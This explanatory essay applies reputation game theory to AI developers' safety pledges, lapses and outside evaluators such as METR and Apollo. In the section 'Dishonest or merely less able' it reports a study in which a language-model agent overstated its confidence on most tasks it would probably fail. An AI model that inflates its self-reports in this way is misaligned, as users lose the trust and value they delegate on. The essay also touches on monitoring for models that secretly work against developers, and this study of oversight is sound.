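*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reported that at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless the day before its listing. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The signatories write in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its safety brand to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

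The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who wants to slow AI development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, suggests that such a mixed group could agree only because the wording was vague, and that some signatories had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open AI models and believes that Anthropic is seeking power, refused to sign because he found the text too strong.

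Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says that many safety groups agreed in private but feared losing relationships or funding. If so, the list understates how widespread the criticism is, though outsiders have only his word for it.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of the evidence. None of the affiliations on the list is a post at Anthropic, so the signatories were probably judging mainly from public facts, and 80 people who have read the same policy don't supply 80 separate observations. An observer should weigh the facts they cite:

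- **Self-improving AI.** In its prospectus Anthropic describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint. It also warns there that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Whether this is hypocrisy depends on whether a careful company has to stay at the frontier, which Calvin and Amodei had already disputed in October.
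- **The weakened pledge.** This is the February revision again. The word "quietly" in the statement is unfair, since Anthropic announced the change in a long public post and gave its reasons.
- **Lobbying.** The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic resisted bills in California and New York. The record on California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, is mixed. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but it never formally supported the bill, Exame reports. The Center's sharper point is that the company supports rules it already meets and resists those that would limit its plans.

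Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. A week after the listing, Amodei touched on the first charge in a post answering rival executives. Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând* reports that he accepted that it might be necessary to limit self-improvement and that it would not be safe to let Claude do this work alone, but didn't say what the limit should be. A specific limit, published before the company reaches it, would be better evidence than this concession.

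### OpenAI's computing power and its escape clause

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

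Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI didn't announce that it was changing the promise. Outsiders learned of the shortfall from people inside the company. The pledge was loose enough to make a breach hard to prove, and OpenAI could say that the four years weren't over and that other teams had taken on the work. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI let the pledge lapse. Perhaps 20% of committed developers and 60% of imitators would have done the same, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.33. An observer who doubts the sources should use a figure closer to 1.

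A change of motives explains this case better than it explains Anthropic's. OpenAI's safety-minded directors lost their seats after the pledge and before the team was disbanded. But an imitator could also have made the pledge in 2023 to attract researchers, then withheld resources from the team once they had joined. If the change of directors explains the broken pledge, promises the new leadership has made since should hold up better, because the people who made them are still in charge. If OpenAI was imitating, its newer promises should fail in the same way when they become hard to keep.

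In April 2025 OpenAI explicitly added to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, make the adjustment public, judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

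This resembles the exception that Anthropic had added six months earlier. Stating the condition in advance is more honest than announcing it later, but it also lets a developer blame a rival for almost any relaxation. If 60% of committed developers and 80% of imitators would add such a clause, the likelihood ratio is 0.75. The clause should become more informative with use, because a conditional promiser would invoke it openly and name the rival, whereas an imitator would be tempted to weaken its safeguards without invoking it.

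### Late reports at Google DeepMind and xAI

Some lapses consist only of publishing late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of violating commitments that it and other developers had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The company said it was fulfilling them. A sincere company in a rush could easily have been late, as could one that cared more about the launch. If 30% of committed developers and 40% of imitators would have published late, then a late report multiplies the odds that a developer is committed by 0.75.

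xAI made the same commitments in Seoul, which included publishing a safety framework. In February 2025 it issued a draft that covered only future models and said that a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published the framework in August. A young company with few safety staff might have struggled to write one. But xAI had chosen the deadline itself, and a framework is cheap to produce compared with the models that it covers. If 25% of committed developers and 50% of imitators would have been that late, the ratio is 0.5.

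Neither delay seems to have benefited the company much. An imitator about to betray its commitments would drop promises because they were burdensome to keep, so these delays look more like indifference or disorganisation. An observer can learn more from the next deadline, because a company that was merely disorganised should improve after public criticism, since improving takes so little effort.

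### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

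OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting *model weights*, the numbers in a trained model that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that guards its weights well may be reluctant to explain how, so a zero doesn't prove neglect. A high score doesn't prove commitment either, because the scores cover only eight commitments. OpenAI ranked first, but its promise of computing power wasn't one of the eight, so the team's complaints didn't affect its ranking.

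The study is more useful for estimating a base rate. Even the best company fell short on part of what it had signed, so an observer who treated every unmet commitment as a betrayal would have to call all 16 companies opportunistic. Unless she accepts that conclusion, she should assume that sincere developers also leave many voluntary promises unfulfilled, at least as far as the public can see, and treat an ordinary lapse as weak evidence of opportunism. A lapse well below the industry's usual standard still deserves more weight.

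### Counting each pledge once

One weakened pledge can cancel the evidence from one costly choice. The likelihood ratio given earlier for refusing the Pentagon's terms was 2, and the one used here for dropping the pledge to pause is 0.5. Their product is 1, so an observer who began February 2026 with a 0.5 probability that the developer was committed to safety should have ended the month with the same probability.

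She can easily reach a different answer by counting the same decision more than once. The revised policy, the complaints about it in October and the MisAnthropic Statement in November all concern one choice Anthropic made in February. Its refusal, the lawsuit that followed and the government business it lost also result largely from one choice.

| How she counts | Combined ratio | Her probability, starting from 0.5 |
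|---|---|---|
| Each choice once | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 |
| The pledge three times, the refusal once | 2 × 0.125 = 0.25 | 0.2 |
| The refusal three times, the pledge once | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 0.8 |

A critic at 0.2 and an admirer at 0.8 could agree about how revealing each choice was. For each later step, the observer can ask whether the developer was still free to act differently. Almost any company would have sued after refusing and facing government retaliation, so Anthropic's lawsuit adds little evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic was free to leave its outside reviews as they were, so giving its trustees power over them was a separate choice and should get its own ratio, probably a small one.

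The refusal and the dropped pledge are also evidence about different promises. An observer who wants to know whether Anthropic would halt a dangerous training run should give the dropped pledge more weight than the refusal, because the Pentagon never asked the company to keep training.

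## Watching conduct that outsiders see poorly

People notice when a developer refuses a government contract, but the developer can cut a safety test short without telling anyone. Outsiders then have to judge its testing by how the model behaves, which also depends on luck, since a model may misbehave despite careful testing or behave perfectly without any. Economists have studied reputation under these conditions, and some of their conclusions differ from those of the 1982 models.

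### Judging a developer by its results

Suppose an outside tester gives each new model a clean or a bad report. A model gets a clean report 90% of the time if its developer kept its promises, and 60% of the time if it didn't. An observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is committed, and expects an imitator to be cheating already.

A clean report multiplies the odds of commitment by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises her probability only to 14%. If she could see the conduct itself, a single kept promise would raise it to 100%. A committed developer needs about ten of these reports to bring her probability to 50%.

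Noise also makes cheating less risky. A bad report multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so a reputation of 99% falls only to 96%. In the 1982 models, a single betrayal would have reduced it to zero.

### What a patient imitator can count on

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a minimum that a patient imitator can earn. They started with conduct that everyone sees, whether or not the audience trusts the developer at that stage. An example would be a company that publishes all its test records, including those for models nobody has bought yet.

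They count the times the developer surprises the audience by honouring its promise. The audience withholds trust only if it thinks the chance of the developer doing so is below its risk threshold, *r*. By Bayes' rule, each surprise therefore multiplies the developer's reputation by more than 1/*r*. With *r* = 0.5 and a starting reputation, *p*, of 0.1, the first surprise lifts the reputation above 0.2, the second above 0.4 and the third above 0.8, after which the audience has to trust the developer. In general, the audience can withhold trust fewer than ln *p* ÷ ln *r* times.

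An imitator that always honours therefore misses at most three stages of trust in this example. If it earns 1 at each trusted stage and nothing at the others, its average payoff is at least β³, which is 0.73 when the discount factor β is 0.9 and 0.97 when β is 0.99. This bound holds in every equilibrium, even when the game never ends, a case in which Milgrom and Roberts had found too many equilibria to predict much.

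In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Fudenberg and Levine extended the result to noisy reports of conduct. The reports only have to differ, on average, depending on whether a commitment is honoured or betrayed. The audience learns more slowly from noisy reports, so the imitator has to be more patient to secure the same payoff.

The later paper also covers a reputation for honouring promises only some of the time. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the audience thinks the developer might be a type that honours slightly more than half of its promises, which is just enough for the audience to trust it. A very patient imitator with a temptation ratio of 3 can then average nearly 2 by behaving like that type, compared with 1 for always honouring.

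Neither result helps a distrusted developer whose conduct stays hidden until somebody trusts it, because the count of surprises never starts.

### Why a false reputation wears out

An imitator can't keep up a false reputation for ever if the audience sees only noisy results. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved this in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. If the developer is in fact an imitator, the audience's probability that it is committed falls towards zero in the long run, in every equilibrium. The theorem needs several conditions:

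- The game has no end, and the developer's type never changes.
- Every result can follow from either kind of conduct, so no single result proves a betrayal.
- With enough results, the audience can work out how often the developer honours its promises.
- The committed type always behaves in the same way, the audience has one best response to it, and an imitator would gain by betraying an audience that responded like that.

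The proof supposes that an imitator keeps its reputation. The audience would then have stopped learning, which can happen only if it expects both types to behave alike from then on. But an audience so sure of good conduct would attribute almost any bad report to chance. The imitator could cheat at little risk, so it would. The two types would then behave differently, and the audience would start learning again.

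This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine. An imitator can earn well for a long time and still eventually lose its reputation, because payoffs in the distant future count for little today. The more patient the imitator is, the longer it can wait.

The theorem gives no date by which observers will learn, because learning may take almost any length of time. The next table uses the tester's reports from the earlier example. It shows roughly how many reports an observer needs before her probability that an imitator is committed falls from 90% to 10%, if she knows how often an imitator would cheat.

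| How often the imitator cheats | Reports needed | Time with one report a month |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 14 | 14 months |
| Half of the time | 48 | 4 years |
| One time in five | 255 | 21 years |
| One time in twenty | 3,700 | About 300 years |

A real observer doesn't know which row applies, and the imitator can move to a lower row whenever its reputation starts to fall. The observer could shorten the wait by collecting more reports, or more accurate ones. The theorem also doesn't apply if the people in charge may change, since a hidden change of type can sustain a reputation.

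### Looking careful instead of being careful

The wish for a good reputation can also make an honest party behave badly. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with the example of a car mechanic. Half of the cars he sees need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only he can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a dishonest one replaces every engine. Motorists see his past repairs but never learn which ones the cars needed.

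A new engine therefore makes the mechanic look worse, even when the car needed one. Suppose his reputation is only just good enough for motorists to hire him. Replacing one more engine would drive them away for good, so he does a tune-up whatever the car needs. Motorists can foresee this and don't hire him, so he needs a slightly better reputation. But the same problem then arises at that reputation, and so on. If the mechanic is patient enough, almost all trade disappears, even though he is honest and wants to do good work.

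Something similar could happen with delayed releases. Suppose a committed developer finds that half of its models need extra safety work, while a careless one never delays. Outsiders see the delays but not the test results. If they think the developer is 30% likely to be committed, a release on schedule lowers that to 18%, even if the model was perfectly safe. If they stop trusting the developer below 25%, it has a reason to delay a safe model. A hospital would then wait longer for a tool it needs, and the safety staff would spend the delay on a model that didn't need more work.

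The comparison is weak in one respect, because Ely and Välimäki's dishonest mechanic never imitates the honest one, while an opportunistic developer could also delay a model for show. If it did, outsiders would learn less from delays, and a committed developer would lose less by releasing on schedule. The pressure to delay needlessly should therefore be greatest when delays are too expensive for imitators to copy.

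Outsiders could relieve the pressure by finding out why a developer delayed. Ely and Välimäki also found that a single motorist who keeps coming back can avoid the collapse, because she is willing to risk a few bad repairs to learn whether the mechanic is honest. A regulator or a large customer could do the same more easily than a stream of new users.

### Dishonest or merely less able

A bad result may come from bad faith or from lack of skill, and outsiders usually have to judge both at once. In *The Confidence Game*, an AI agent reports how confident it is that it can do a task, and a user decides whether to hand the task over. The agent earns a fee whenever the user hands over the task, even if the agent then fails at it. The user doesn't know how honest or how capable the agent is.

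Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed every report, she would take a failure for an honest mistake. A dishonest agent could then claim to be confident about a task it expected to fail, without damaging its reputation for honesty. It might also understate its confidence, so that she does the task herself and never sees the agent fail.

A language model playing the agent was told its true chance of success, yet it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. As a result, users lost 68% of what they could have gained by delegating. Even a very sophisticated user could not have recovered most of that loss (71%), because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

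The game is about an AI agent, but developers also make claims that may turn out wrong. Here are made-up probabilities that a developer's model will show a serious fault within a year.

| | Able developer | Less able developer |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 5% | 40% |
| Opportunistic | 20% | 60% |

Suppose an observer initially thinks all four kinds of developer are equally likely, and then the model shows a fault. Her probability that the developer is able falls from 50% to 20%, but her probability that it is committed falls only to 36%. The same fault would have lowered her probability of commitment to 20% if she had already known that the developer was able, but only to 40% if she had known that it was less able.

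An imitator caught in a breach does better if people blame incompetence rather than bad faith. A company that blames a misconfigured test environment for a break-in gives up some of its reputation for skill to protect its reputation for good faith. The explanation may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the company's records.

### Raising the stakes in steps

An audience that can't see well can still limit its stakes. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Joel Watson studied partners who doubt each other's motives and let the stakes of their relationship grow over time. Partners who want to cooperate can do so however pessimistic they are at first, as long as they start small enough. An early betrayal then does less damage.

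A customer who buys only once needs the same odds that a developer is committed whether the task is small or large, because the possible loss and the possible gain shrink together. A lasting partner can accept worse odds on a small task, because it can use what it learns in later dealings. Suppose 30% of developers are committed, and a partner gains or loses an amount equal to the stakes. If every imitator betrays it at stakes of 1, the partner loses 0.4 on average. It can then deal only with the committed developers at stakes of 100, which gives an expected gain of 30 when averaged over all the developers it tried.

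That works only if the imitators betray early, but the timing rule gives them a reason to wait when the stakes are rising. The table shows when three kinds of imitator would betray a partner that raises the stakes at least a hundredfold, then holds them there, and trusts each developer until it sees a betrayal. *B* is the temptation ratio.

| Growth per stage | Stages it takes | *B* = 10, β = 0.5 | *B* = 3, β = 0.5 | *B* = 3, β = 0.9 |
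|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 | At the first stage | At the first stage | Not while the stakes last |
| 50% | 12 | At the first stage | At the top | Not while the stakes last |
| 100% | 7 | At the top | At the top | Not while the stakes last |

Slow growth exposes both impatient imitators while the stakes are tiny, but the partner waits 26 stages for the full benefit. Fast growth brings the benefit sooner, but it lets both impatient imitators reach the highest stakes with clean records. No schedule in the table exposes the patient one. *Essays on the Theory of Bargaining and Economics of Matching Platforms* (Park, 2022) also finds benefits in going slowly. In its model, adversaries who bargain while building trust do better if they build it more slowly than earlier theory recommended.

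With AI, the audience may not be able to choose how quickly the stakes rise. Anthropic raised them gradually by offering Mythos to selected partners first, but it chose the steps itself. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the OpenAI test that led to the break-in on Hugging Face's systems.

The pace also seems to be increasing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Better benchmark scores don't necessarily raise the stakes proportionally. But if the stakes had been growing by 50% a year and two years of growth now took one, they would grow by 125% a year, and an imitator that would have betrayed early might wait instead.

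### Letting evaluators inside

Outsiders who can't slow a developer down can try to see more of what it does. If the stakes stay constant and an imitator loses all trust once caught, it benefits from cheating in secret unless the chance of being caught at each stage is above (*B* − 1)(1 − β)/β. With *B* = 3 and β = 0.9, this threshold is 22%.

An evaluator raises the chance of exposure only if the public hears what it finds, so its freedom to publish matters as much as its access. Suppose an evaluator would notice 40% of hidden betrayals, but the company can keep half of those findings from the public. The chance of exposure is then 20%, and the imitator cheats. If the company can withhold only a quarter of the findings, the chance is 30%, and the imitator behaves.

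On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

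Anthropic announced the first results a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover.

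These terms came out of a negotiation. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks studying the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intended. Goodfire will study the inner workings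 of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Zvi welcomes the work and thinks OpenAI chose well, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's promise. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of the four is checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also think the company has retreated from the promise. They know the company from inside, though they also have reason to resent it.

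In each of these arrangements the developer picked the evaluator. Access and publication rights vary much more.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, inside Anthropic | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exceptions | Findings without approval, subject to redactions it can dispute |
| SecureBio, for Anthropic | Material on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
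| Apollo, for OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not a finding just for being unfavourable |
| Transluce, for OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that something had been left out, but not what it was.

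After two public promises, an imitator would have found it awkward to refuse all evaluators. It would have preferred short, narrow projects, because they leave most hidden betrayals undetected. Anthropic's terms with METR are harder for an imitator to accept. If 80% of committed developers and 60% of imitators would have offered them, the likelihood ratio is 1.3. For OpenAI's terms, 80% and 70% seem more accurate, which gives a ratio of 1.1. OpenAI calls its agreements a first phase, so the next round could bring the promised access.

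### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it began working inside the company. One review (METR, 2026) examined the February report's argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field.

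The miscounted answer could have been carelessness or spin, and one answer isn't enough to tell which. A pattern of errors that all favoured the company would be stronger evidence of spin, and a reviewer who returns every few months is well placed to notice one.

The terms of a review published in October allowed Anthropic to veto the whole text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic required no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning better than its facts.

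METR investigated much more thoroughly for two documents it published on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares. It studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

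That is awkward for Anthropic, because an imitator close to breaking its commitments would be slow to admit that it had crossed a threshold. But a sincere company could also have judged the evidence differently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, and says that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it.

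Readers can't easily form their own view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could speed up other developers. A committed developer and an imitator would both give that reason, and it may be a good one, since instructions for faster AI research would help a reckless rival. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR is more independent.

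SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that the rules for accountants would disqualify much of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic. He also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which partly answer his complaint about publication but not the one about authority.

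METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. Its findings on the February survey and the threshold are evidence that it doesn't just say what Anthropic wants. A friendly reviewer might still choose gentler questions, which would be much harder to notice.

As a partial remedy, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, along with their verdicts. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly one. Heavy redaction weakens this remedy, since outside scientists can't check evidence they never see. Cotra also doubts that the work should currently be called "verification", because developers' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

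### What the laws and the White House accord require

Developers have more freedom in choosing their evaluators than listed companies have in choosing their auditors. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could say so and still comply. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an independent check of reports on internal use either.

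Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A company is excused if its model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary, the company picks the evaluator, and the full results go to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

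In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic describes it. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and a promise to "partner" with an evaluator lets the company choose the evaluator, so an imitator could satisfy the accord as easily as a committed developer could. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfil the accord. Zvi finds that plausible, but he thinks they fall well short of Altman's own promise.

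Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request its own outside reviews and could choose different reviewers than the company's managers would. It hadn't requested a review of the August report when Zvi wrote about that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A review that the trustees requested from a critic of the company would be better evidence than one from a reviewer the managers picked.

### Who goes on checking

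This monitoring needs continued support, and people may lose interest when nothing goes wrong. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues modelled this problem with users who can follow a good news outlet, follow a poor one, trust every developer or trust none. The good outlet correctly identifies unsafe developers 90% of the time, but following it has a cost. The poor one is free but no more accurate than a coin toss.

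In one version, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.05 for the good outlet. With these payoffs, paying beats trusting every developer only while fewer than 88% of developers are safe. A developer gains 0.4 from each user and spends an extra 0.2 to make its product safe, which is worthwhile only while more than 62.5% of users follow the good outlet.

The two conditions work against each other. Once nearly all developers are safe, users stop paying for information and trust everybody. Unsafe developers then return and exploit this trust until enough users start paying again. The simulations repeated this cycle many times, but from some starting points (38.6% of those tried in one set of runs) they ended with no safe developers and no users.

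None of these developers is building a reputation in the 1982 sense, but the model shows how good conduct can reduce the scrutiny that produced it. A patient imitator wouldn't have to wait for a special moment to betray people's trust, because it could behave well until they stopped watching.

Investigators can lose interest too. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) model commentators who either pay for an investigation or guess. The payoffs imply that a commentator investigates only if the cost is less than the chance of guessing wrong times the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. If the reward and penalty are each 1 and guesses are wrong half of the time, a commentator will investigate only if it costs less than 1.

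The researchers keep the chance of a wrong guess fixed. If it could change, the commentator would lose interest as developers improved. When 95% of developers are safe, she can call them all safe and be wrong only 5% of the time, so finding out the truth is worth at most 0.1 to her.

METR is funded by donations rather than subscriptions, so its income is protected if readers lose interest, but not if donors do. If the law required an audit every year regardless of the developer's record, audits would continue through quiet periods, when users and reporters see the least reason to pay for them.
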